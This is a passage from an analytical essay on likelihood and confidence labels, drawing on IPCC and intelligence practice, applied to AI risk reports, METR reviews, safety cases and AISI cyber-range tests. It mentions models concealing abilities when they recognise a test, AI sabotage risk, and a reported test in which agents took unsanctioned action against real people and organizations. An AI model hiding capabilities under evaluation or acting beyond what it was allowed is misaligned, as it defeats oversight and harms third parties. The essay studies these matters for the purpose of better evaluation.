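The first finding leaves at most a 34 percent chance for everything outside its temperature range, which implies high confidence that the chance of more than 6 °C was no greater than 34 percent. The second finding gives medium confidence that this chance was no greater than 10 percent. If a confidence level belongs to an outcome, one outcome seems to have two levels. The conflict goes away if the level belongs to the stated probability range, because the evidence was strong that the chance was below about a third and weaker that it was below a tenth. On that reading, an author can always raise the confidence level by widening the probability range, so the level is meaningless unless the range is printed with it.

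### What IPCC experts think the labels mean

Kause and colleagues surveyed experts who were contributing to the IPCC's sixth round of reports in 2018, asking how familiar they were with the guidance note and how often they followed it.

| Discipline | Familiar or very familiar | Follow it always or very frequently |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 87% | 81% |
| Earth sciences | 73% | 69% |
| Life sciences | 66% | 52% |
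| Social sciences | 64% | 53% |
| Engineering | 64% | 50% |

The first row represents only 16 people, so 81 percent is 13 of them. About half of the 346 people who opened the survey never gave their discipline, and those who cared about uncertainty language were probably more likely to finish. The ordering still makes sense, because the scales suit people who work with measurements and models. A respondent from a field the scales suit less well asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

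The experts then assigned confidence levels to combinations of evidence and agreement. Consistent with the note, they gave higher levels when either was stronger, with somewhat more weight on evidence. But when both were low, only 12 percent declined to give a confidence level, although under the note authors should report only the evidence and agreement ratings in that case.

The last task bears on whether people treat a lower confidence level as a lower probability, a question Duke's experiments left open. Kause and colleagues asked the experts what range of probabilities they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with high or medium confidence. The table shows how many experts gave a range inside the official one.

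| | High confidence | Medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (66–100%) | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely (0–10%) | 42% | 20% |

When the likelihood terms were paired with medium rather than high confidence, the experts' ranges became a little wider and moved toward 50 percent for both terms. They interpreted "very unlikely" with medium confidence as more probable than "very unlikely" with high confidence. So they treated weaker confidence as a reason to discount the likelihood term, whether that term was high or low, rather than as a sign of lower probability.

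That may be reasonable, and the guidance doesn't include a rule for how readers should combine the two labels, so the low scores for medium confidence are not simply errors. The results for high confidence are harder to excuse. Half or more of the ranges fell outside the official limits, even though the people who gave them help write the reports. If they need the numbers printed beside the words, other readers certainly need them too.

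*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a recent preprint, makes the related argument that authors' confidence levels often come from expert judgment that nobody else could replicate. It recommends basing the levels on systematic reviews, which search for and grade all the studies on a question by a fixed method. This could work for climate policies that researchers have evaluated many times, but it would be much less useful for a risk that only three studies have examined.

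### Governments at the table

Government delegates approve each IPCC summary sentence by sentence, and defined terms give them specific wording to argue about. *Uncertainty* describes the two-week online meeting in 2021 that approved the physical science summary of the sixth report. Saudi Arabia objected to "unequivocally" in the statement that humans have warmed the climate. The authors replied that this was a fact, and the delegates agreed to keep the term but apply it to the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system". Saudi Arabia also opposed replacing "main" with "dominant" in another sentence, arguing that "dominant" was not one of the IPCC's calibrated terms. Germany pushed for stronger wording, asking why a finding was only "virtually certain" when it could be stated as fact.

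The chapter interprets Saudi Arabia's repeated requests for calibrated, quantified language as a way to slow the meeting down and cast doubt on whatever couldn't be quantified. Delegates with a motive to delay would have found other words to dispute, so the labels don't fully explain the delay. The labels also gave the IPCC authors a rule to appeal to, and the authors kept most of what they wanted in the exchanges described. They had less control over how people used the labels outside the meeting. One expert told Kause and colleagues that people often used uncertainty statements to dismiss the IPCC's findings entirely. US officials later used "low confidence" in a similar way against DIA's assessment of the strikes on Iran.

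### "Could not rule out"

The AI documents below are prominent ones that either reach an overall conclusion about a risk or evaluate someone else's conclusion. Anthropic appears more than other developers because it has published separate risk reports and had outsiders review them. This small selection shows what kinds of wording are used, but not how common they are.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest equivalent to an IPCC report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. Governments comment on the text but don't approve it, and the writers had full discretion over its content.

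Its opening summary uses ordinary probability words without defining them numerically. For instance, it says it is "plausible" that AI progress will slow or plateau by 2030, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Those three possibilities cover nearly everything that could happen, so no outcome could prove the sentence wrong. An official would learn more from rough odds on each. The writers were aware of this problem, and Bengio says in his foreword that they drew on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts.

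Bengio and colleagues are more informative about the state of the evidence. They write that harms from scams, blackmail and other criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. A single label such as "medium confidence" would have hidden that difference.

The summary also reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. System cards from that year have similar wording. Anthropic wrote that it could not clearly rule out the risks that call for its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, though it had done so for earlier models. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was treating the model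 as highly capable as a precaution.

"Cannot rule out" gives no probability. A developer could write it about a danger it considers 2 percent likely or 60 percent likely. Whether testers can rule out a danger also depends on how good their tests are, and a developer that ran no tests could rule out nothing. The phrase therefore works like Kent's "possible", as a signal to prepare. That is enough if the developer's policy is to add safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger, and both companies did add them. But the phrase doesn't help anyone who has to decide how much the safeguards are worth.

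Some documents avoid the problem by reporting measurements. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said that AI models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time on average, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Other testers could check these frequencies. But a 50 percent success rate on test tasks does not mean that an attack on a real company has a 50 percent chance of success. Estimating that chance takes the kind of judgment that a likelihood term and a confidence level are meant to describe.

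### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic's risk reports state an overall judgment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic called the overall risk for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible".

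Neither headline gives a number. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, explained the first conclusion in Anthropic's own terms in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It took the conclusion to mean that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions, which replaces the undefined "very low" with the undefined "significant." Some readers will take "very low" to mean 1 percent and others one in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the expected loss is 10,000 lives at the first probability and one life at the second.

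The word "risk" is also difficult to interpret because it usually combines the probability of a harm with its severity. "Not negligible" probably means that the harm is severe enough to deserve attention even if it is very unlikely. This judgment is useful, but a likelihood term is supposed to give only the probability, so that readers can decide for themselves what deserves attention.

The reports' arguments partly make up for this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case against sabotage into numbered claims, on matters such as experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests, and gives the evidence for each. An expert with a few hours to read it can therefore find the weak points, but an official who reads only the conclusion can't tell how strong the evidence is.

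### A reviewer who separated the two questions

METR's reviews come closest to giving both kinds of information. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, has separate headings for whether the report gave adequate information and whether its reasoning was rigorous. Under the first, the reviewers found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in some places.

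The separation mattered more in a review of another part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey about how Claude Opus 4.6 was being used, that there was very low catastrophic risk from that model, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) thought that the survey showed little about the overall risk. The sample was small, the response options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR had found in earlier research that it was hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully.

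The reviewers wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if they had had only the evidence in the report. But other evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. The reviewers therefore agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". In the updated review, written to reflect the changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, they still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

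Michael Hayden tried to draw this distinction about the Syrian reactor, and METR drew it far more clearly, without using the word "confidence". Readers can't mistake the criticism for a claim that the risk is high. They can also see what to fix, because METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer response options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR's verdict still isn't a full paired label, because METR adopts Anthropic's undefined "very low" and rates the evidence in Anthropic's report, not the larger body of evidence behind its own agreement. That larger body includes an absence of public reports, which is weaker evidence if the company best placed to notice such a change would notice it internally first. METR doesn't say in the review how sure it would be without that absence of reports.

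### Threat assessments that use the yardstick

Government analysts have already applied intelligence conventions to AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and, in May 2025, a successor covering the period to 2027. Both use the British probability yardstick, so readers can look up what each term means.

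The yardstick's definitions change how some of the sentences read. The 2024 assessment says there is a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states have enough malware to train an AI model to produce code that evades security filters. In ordinary English that might mean 10 percent, but the yardstick defines it as 40 to 50 percent.

The yardstick doesn't make a vague claim precise, however. The leading judgment in 2024 was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Any increase would make it true, and it would be hard to show that AI had caused the increase. The InterAcademy Council found the same fault in the IPCC's statement about European regions. The 2025 assessment made a more testable judgment, that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent, and the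 judgment has a date, although people could still disagree about what counts as "advanced".

The NCSC's key judgments have no separate confidence levels. The agency combines secret and open sources, and readers can't tell which judgments rest on intercepted messages and which on general reasoning about technology.

| Source | Typical wording | Numerical meaning given | How readers learn about the evidence |
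|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, summary | "plausible", "could not rule out" | No | Prose on each risk |
| OpenAI and Anthropic system cards, 2025 | Cannot rule out; no definitive evidence | No | Test results; no overall rating |
| Anthropic, risk reports | "very low but not negligible" | Not in the headline conclusion | Detailed arguments; no overall rating |
| METR, reviews | Agrees that risk is "very low" | No | Separate findings on information and reasoning |
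| UK AI Security Institute, trends report | Success rates on tests | Yes, but for test tasks | Description of the tests |
| NCSC, threat assessments | "almost certainly", "realistic possibility" | Yes | Little; no confidence levels in key judgments |

### "Epistemic status" and other kinds of confidence

Much AI safety research first appears on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where authors often begin a post with an "epistemic status" line to indicate how seriously readers should take it. There are no fixed terms, so one author may write "speculative" and another may explain that the post is a weekend's work outside their field. An invented example is "Epistemic status: fairly confident in the main argument, but the numbers are guesses."

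In these lines, authors will admit how little time they spent, which official labels often leave out, so a reader can tell an afternoon's thought from a year's research. But one line usually has to cover a whole post with dozens of claims, and it seldom separates how probable the author thinks a claim is from how good the grounds for it are. A phrase like "fairly confident" also can't be scored for accuracy afterward.

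In one well-known labeling system, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives his articles a "confidence" tag that runs from "certain" through "likely" and "possible" to "impossible". He adapted the terms from a list that Rachel Kesselman compiled in a study of the language of National Intelligence Estimates. Because the terms express likelihood, the "confidence" tag shows how probable he thinks his conclusions are.

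"Confidence" has other meanings in AI research that an outsider could easily confuse. A 95 percent confidence interval describes the statistical precision of a measurement, such as a model's score on a test, but not whether the test was worth running. Machine learning researchers also use "confidence" for the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* brings together the machine learning and climate science uses of the word. It studies calibration in AI models using IPCC statements and the confidence levels that climate scientists gave them. Those levels rate evidence and agreement, and the IPCC tells readers not to treat them as probabilities.

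In the summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, in which the Future of Life Institute has experts grade AI companies, a reviewer reported "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time". The reviewer added that the companies' small investment in outside testing lowered that confidence further. Under the definitions in a National Intelligence Estimate, the first remark would mean that the companies probably do detect dangerous capabilities in time, but that the evidence for this is poor. The reviewer plainly doubted that they do.

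## Applying likelihood and confidence labels to AI safety claims

AI test reports mix claims about what happened in a test, why it happened and what would happen elsewhere. No single label suits all three kinds of claim. A tester doesn't need to give odds for a count of successful runs, just as Kent's briefing officer didn't need to give them for a photographed runway.

| Claim | Example | Suitable label |
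|---|---|---|
| Measured result | The model solved the test in 12 of 12 runs | The count, the test conditions and an error range |
| Explanation | It succeeded through better problem-solving, not a lucky starting position | A paired label, with the rival explanations named |
| Forecast outside the test | It could do the same to a company with a security team | A paired label, with a scope and a date |

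### Error ranges for measured rates

A success rate measured over a few runs is imprecise, so it needs an error range. The UK AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The observed rate is 30 percent, but with so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

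The interval accounts only for chance variation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which AI agents worked on a security challenge with access to the open internet and with some safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The interval around that rate is about 4 to 15 percent. But AISI had run the challenge on several models, so 8 percent may not be the rate for any of them, and a different task could produce a very different rate. A confidence level can't fix this, so the tester has to report the rate for each model and describe the task.

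### Zero Energy, labeled three ways

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated network that models try to break into. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far, and its builders did not plant a route for the models to find. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that to succeed, a model had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator account for the network's research section. The models had only this goal and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The company's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

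The labels below are illustrations. They are not AISI's judgments, and another analyst could defend different ones. The first statement covers only the observed result:

> GPT-6.2 Astra took control of Zero Energy's research section in 12 of 12 runs (95% interval for its success rate: 74–100%). Its cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it more access to internal systems than we intended.

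This claim has no likelihood term because it describes something that has already happened. Only a mistake in the record, such as a wrongly scored run, would change it. The denominator depends on whether to count a twelfth run, which GPT-6 Astra began but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. Leaving that run out gives an interval of 72 to 100 percent, and counting it as a failure would reduce the lower bound to 62 percent.

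The choice of statistic also matters. The headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI attributes the models' success to their original security research, in which they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Another possible explanation is the setup error, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the range, though it probably had the same head start, so the head start was probably not enough on its own. Only a rerun without the error can show whether it was necessary.

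The next statement goes beyond the test, to similar networks that nobody is defending:

> GPT-6.2 Astra is very likely (80–95%) to take control of a new network of similar size and design in at least five of ten runs if it has the same starting access, its safeguards are off and there is no security team. We have moderate confidence in the basis for this judgment. Two models solved Zero Energy in 23 completed runs without a planted route, but every run was against the same network.

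The last clause is the main reason not to write "high". An analyst who starts from a flat distribution and sees 12 successes in 12 runs would put the chance of success in another run on Zero Energy at 13 in 14, or 93 percent. If the analyst counts networks instead of runs, there has been one success in one attempt, and the same formula gives only 2 in 3 for the next network. The label is higher than 2 in 3 because AISI designed Zero Energy to be hard and had experts review its security, while many networks of its size have had less attention to their security.

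Success on several networks designed by other teams would justify high confidence. The probability should fall if all 23 runs depended on one unusual weakness, or if the models failed once AISI installed newer security updates or turned on Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. AISI had turned Credential Guard off because it worked badly in the simulation. The judgment doesn't extend to most large companies, whose networks have cloud services, real users and years of accumulated clutter.

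The inference to defended networks has much less behind it:

> GPT-6.2 Astra is unlikely (20–45%) to take control of a similar network in at least five of ten runs if a security team is monitoring it and can disconnect a suspicious machine within 20 minutes. We have low confidence in the basis for this judgment. None of the runs included a security team, so we are reasoning from how long the attacks took and from exercises with human attackers.

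A median attack of 15 hours gives defenders many chances to notice something, but security teams differ greatly in how well they detect attacks. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes exercises in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked two organizations with the same methods. Staff at one disconnected infected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded because the real alarms were lost among thousands of false ones. CISA's team took control of the Windows domain at both, so fast detection does not guarantee a successful defense. The statement therefore has to specify the kind of security team.

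*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 percent of "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware but no "Elite" ones. It solved only 30 percent of "Medium" challenges, so the difficulty grades are a rough guide at best.

A trial with a working security team would do most to change this judgment. AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, outside the network and inside it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Those tests would mainly inform the judgment about undefended networks. AISI may be able to learn something sooner by counting the alerts that the range's automated protection raised in existing runs and showing them to a security team. A handful of alerts in 15 hours would make the attack look more dangerous than a few thousand would.

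"Unlikely" is not reassuring here, because an attacker who can try many companies for a few hundred dollars each doesn't need good odds against any one of them. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The warning is sensible, but an official deciding how much to spend would want to know which part of it is based on tests and which on inference.

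None of the three statements covers the public version of the model either. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. A forecast about public use would need its own label, and evidence about how often people get around those safeguards.

### Failures below 1 percent

The lowest term in ICD 203, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5 percent. This is low enough for most political events, which happen once or not at all. But an AI model may do the same task a million times, so even a 1 percent failure rate would mean 10,000 failures.

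| Failure rate per run | Expected failures in a million runs | Failure-free test runs needed to support the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | About 3 million |

The last column uses a standard rule of thumb. If testers see no failures in *n* independent runs, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand runs without a failure are thus consistent with a rate as high as about 0.3 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. Few testers can run a long task that many times, so claims about very rare failures also need support from an argument about how the system works.

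The right likelihood term also depends on how many runs or how long a period the claim covers. If a system fails once in a million runs on average, the chance of a failure in the next run is far below anything on the scale, but the chance of at least one failure in the next million runs is 63 percent, which is "likely". Writers should give rare rates as frequencies ("about 1 in 100,000 runs") and use likelihood terms only for a stated number of runs or period.

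Small failure rates also add up when someone keeps trying to cause the failure, so the share of requests a model refuses is not an estimate of how often a determined attacker fails. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 59 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits and extra monitoring to accounts it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

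### Claims that depend on each other

Most dangers require several things to be true at once. Suppose a model is likely to be able to break into a certain kind of network, and attackers are likely to find a way around its safeguards. Each claim has a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is between 30 percent (0.55 × 0.55) and 64 percent (0.80 × 0.80). A reader who sees only the two "likely" labels can't tell whether the combination is "unlikely", "roughly even chance" or "likely".

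The range is even wider if the claims are not independent. Two claims at 55 percent could have as little as a 10 percent chance of both being true, if one tends to be false when the other is true. Two claims at 80 percent could have as much as an 80 percent chance of both being true, if they are always true or false together. The writer should therefore label the conclusion directly and explain how the claims behind it are related.

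The problem is acute in a safety case, where a long argument has to support one conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, to a small part of an argument that a model could not do serious harm through cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and each needed about 99.3 percent confidence for the whole part to reach 95 percent.

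Seven independent components at 99.3 percent each give a combined probability of about 95 percent. The other method adds up the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7 percent come to about 5 percent. The intelligence scale can't express a 99.3 percent standard because "almost certain" stops at 99 percent. Seven independent components at 99 percent would give only 93 percent, and seven "very likely" components would give between 21 and 70 percent.

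Barrett and colleagues caution that this result depends on the structure of the argument. They assumed that every component had to hold and that the components were independent. An argument with alternative lines of support could give the claim a higher probability. If two independent arguments each had an 80 percent chance of establishing the same claim, the chance that at least one did so would be 96 percent. Two arguments that rely on the same test would not be independent, because both would fail if the model concealed its abilities in that test.

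Treating components as independent can overstate or understate the chance that the whole argument holds. It understates the chance if the same hidden flaw would undermine several components at once. Adding up the doubts gives the worst case however the components are related, and for small doubts the result is almost the same as multiplying. The main difficulty is reaching 99.3 percent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can do so where a component depends on judgments about the future, and they expect a complete safety case to be harder than a fragment.

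They use "confidence" to mean a probability, the degree of belief that the argument adequately supports its claim, and keep it separate from any probability within the claim. They compare it to the record of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times in 20, but the analogy is imperfect because that forecaster could just say there is a 95 percent chance of sun. Their other example, a claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more than some figure, shows the distinction more clearly. A developer can raise that figure to justify more confidence in the argument, much as an IPCC author can justify more confidence by widening a range.

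To estimate probabilities, Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing a panel of experts with several language models that revise their estimates over successive rounds. Other people could repeat this procedure, unlike one engineer's hunch. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Someone would have to score such a panel on questions with known answers before relying on it for a safety case.

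### How AI testing differs from intelligence work

Under ODNI's directive, analysts should describe whatever affects the quality of their sources, including age, bias, motivation and possible deception. All four apply to AI tests, but in different ways.

Claims that a model can't or won't do something dangerous should usually get a lower confidence level than claims that it can, even with the same number of runs. A human source may invent a weapons program or hide one, whereas a model that recognizes a test may hide an ability but can't fake recovering an administrator's password. Success in a capability test is therefore strong evidence that the model has the ability, while failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting, and describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". In tests of behavior,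 an agent that attacks real organizations has shown that it will do so, while good behavior may only mean that the agent recognized the test.

AI testers also have advantages over intelligence analysts, because they can run the same model hundreds of times, change one detail and compare the results. Analysts estimating the likelihood of a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951 could not repeat the situation to see how often an invasion followed.

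Developers, however, often judge their own products. An intelligence agency may be under political pressure, but it does not sell the missile it is assessing. A developer might play down a danger to avoid delaying a launch, or play up a capability to impress customers. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top cyber danger level in its safety framework. A model can qualify in either of two ways:

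- It finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It plans and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

AISI said its results supported OpenAI's later "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The evidence from Zero Energy bears mainly on the second route. Labeling each route separately would show which one the rating depends on, just as separating the two claims about al-Kibar would have helped President Bush. Outside reviewers should write down their own labels before they see the developer's, so that they don't settle near them. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers bring in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the safety case.

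AI evidence also goes out of date faster than most intelligence. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate implies growth by a factor of about 2.8 and the second by a factor of about 5.9. Performance can also differ between versions of a model with the same name. After publishing its first results on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version that did better and completed both of the ranges AISI had at the time. A label should therefore name the exact version tested and include an expiry date.

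Some claims will never resolve, even if they include a date. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that keeping pace with frontier AI would "almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the decade to come." NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors". "Almost certainly" and "unlikely" have official probability ranges, but reasonable people could disagree forever about what counts as "critical" or as "fundamentally" changing a goal.

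A forecast with a date can have the same problem. In 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated, advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027, and that date is now close. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated hardened network from start to finish without human help. Whoever scores the judgment will have to decide whether it covered only attacks on real victims. The NCSC could have settled this in 2025 by adding a sentence to the forecast.

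Precautions can also make a warning hard to check. If a developer adds safeguards because a model might help someone build a weapon, and nobody builds one, no one learns whether the warning was right. The best remedy is to pair the warning with a related prediction that will be tested, such as how well novices will do in a supervised trial with the safeguards off. The forecaster's record on such predictions is indirect evidence of how reliable their uncheckable warnings are.

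### Objections to adopting the labels

Some researchers will object, as Kent's poets did, that the labels make guesses look more precise than they are. That objection is fair, because nobody can derive the 20 to 45 percent in the example above from AISI's data. But readers will form some estimate anyway, and without a label they may base it on the most precise number available, 12 out of 12, which is more misleading than a wide range labeled low confidence.

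Authors could reasonably decline to give odds, as the IPCC allows, when a claim is only background. When a release depends on the claim, the stricter US rule, which requires odds, is better. A company that releases a model has already acted as if the danger were small enough to accept, so it should be able to say roughly how small it thinks the danger is.

Confidence levels are harder to defend. AI developers could easily repeat the US agencies' apparent habit of choosing "moderate" by default, and critics or companies could cite "low confidence" to dismiss a warning they dislike. Requiring authors to explain both why the level is not higher and why it is not lower would discourage defaulting to "moderate". If an author can't explain both, the report should omit the level and keep the description of the evidence, which seems to help readers more. The format can't stop people from quoting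 "low confidence" out of context, but stating what evidence is missing makes the distortion easier to expose.

The labels also take work. Labeling every statement in a long system card would waste time and bury the important judgments, so authors should label only the few on which a decision depends. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test. Writing three labeled judgments about the result might take a few people a day, which is little extra work for making the test easier to interpret. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence but concluded that trying to do so could still improve a safety case by exposing the doubts in it.

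Legal risk may deter companies from publishing these labels more than the work of producing them does. A company's lawyers are likely to object to publishing a 20 to 45 percent chance that its product could break into a defended network, because a plaintiff could quote the figure after an attack. Vague wording is safer for the company because it gives no specific estimate, but that also makes it less useful to everyone else. Regulators could ask for the labels confidentially, or require them from all developers so that no company is put at a disadvantage for being candid. Independent testers have less to lose and could adopt the labels first.

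The main advantage of likelihood labels over ordinary prose is that they make it possible to keep a record of accuracy. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," which is too vague to score. Had AISI published a forecast that the range was very likely to remain unsolved until June 2027, it would now count as one clear miss. Many such forecasts would show whether AISI's estimates were consistently too low and by how much.

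AI forecasts could build a track record quickly because many concern tests that someone will run within months. If ten organizations each published ten labeled forecasts a quarter, they would produce 400 a year. Standard scoring methods could detect serious overconfidence with that many forecasts, but testing whether the confidence levels are informative would take longer. Authors could improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so an outside body should set some questions for everyone to answer.

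### A minimal format

A short form can hold everything a reader needs to use or dispute a forecast. Like the earlier labels, the example below is an illustration; it concerns AISI's planned retest.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | GPT-6.2 Astra is likely (55–80%) to solve the next version of Zero Energy from outside the network in at least half of its runs. |
| Confidence | Low. |
| Basis | The model solved the current version in 12 of 12 runs, but a setup error let it bypass the machines on the network's edge. It is not "moderate" because no run clearly tested that step. "Low" is the bottom level. |
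| Scope | The version AISI tested in November 2026, with safeguards off, no security team and a similar time limit. |
| Date | Written December 5, 2026. Expires at the end of June 2027 if AISI has not run the test. |
| What would change it | Up if logs show that the model also broke into the edge machines without using the error. Down if AISI strengthens those machines before the retest. |

Almost all of this comes from earlier work. The likelihood term comes from Kent and ICD 203, and the printed range follows experiments by Wintle and colleagues and others. The confidence, basis and "what would change it" fields also come from ICD 203. The basis field serves the same purpose as the IPCC's "traceable account". Friedman and Zeckhauser argued for telling decision-makers how far an estimate might move. In safety engineering, authors using Assurance 2.0 list the doubts that could defeat a claim,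 an approach Barrett and colleagues applied to AI. The scope and date fields matter more for AI than for most intelligence because the same model behaves differently with and without its safeguards, and its successor may be released within weeks.

Authors should specify a claim's scope before choosing a likelihood. Otherwise, one author may estimate the chance of a break-in from outside the network while another estimates the chance from inside, and they could agree on "likely" without noticing that they are answering different questions.
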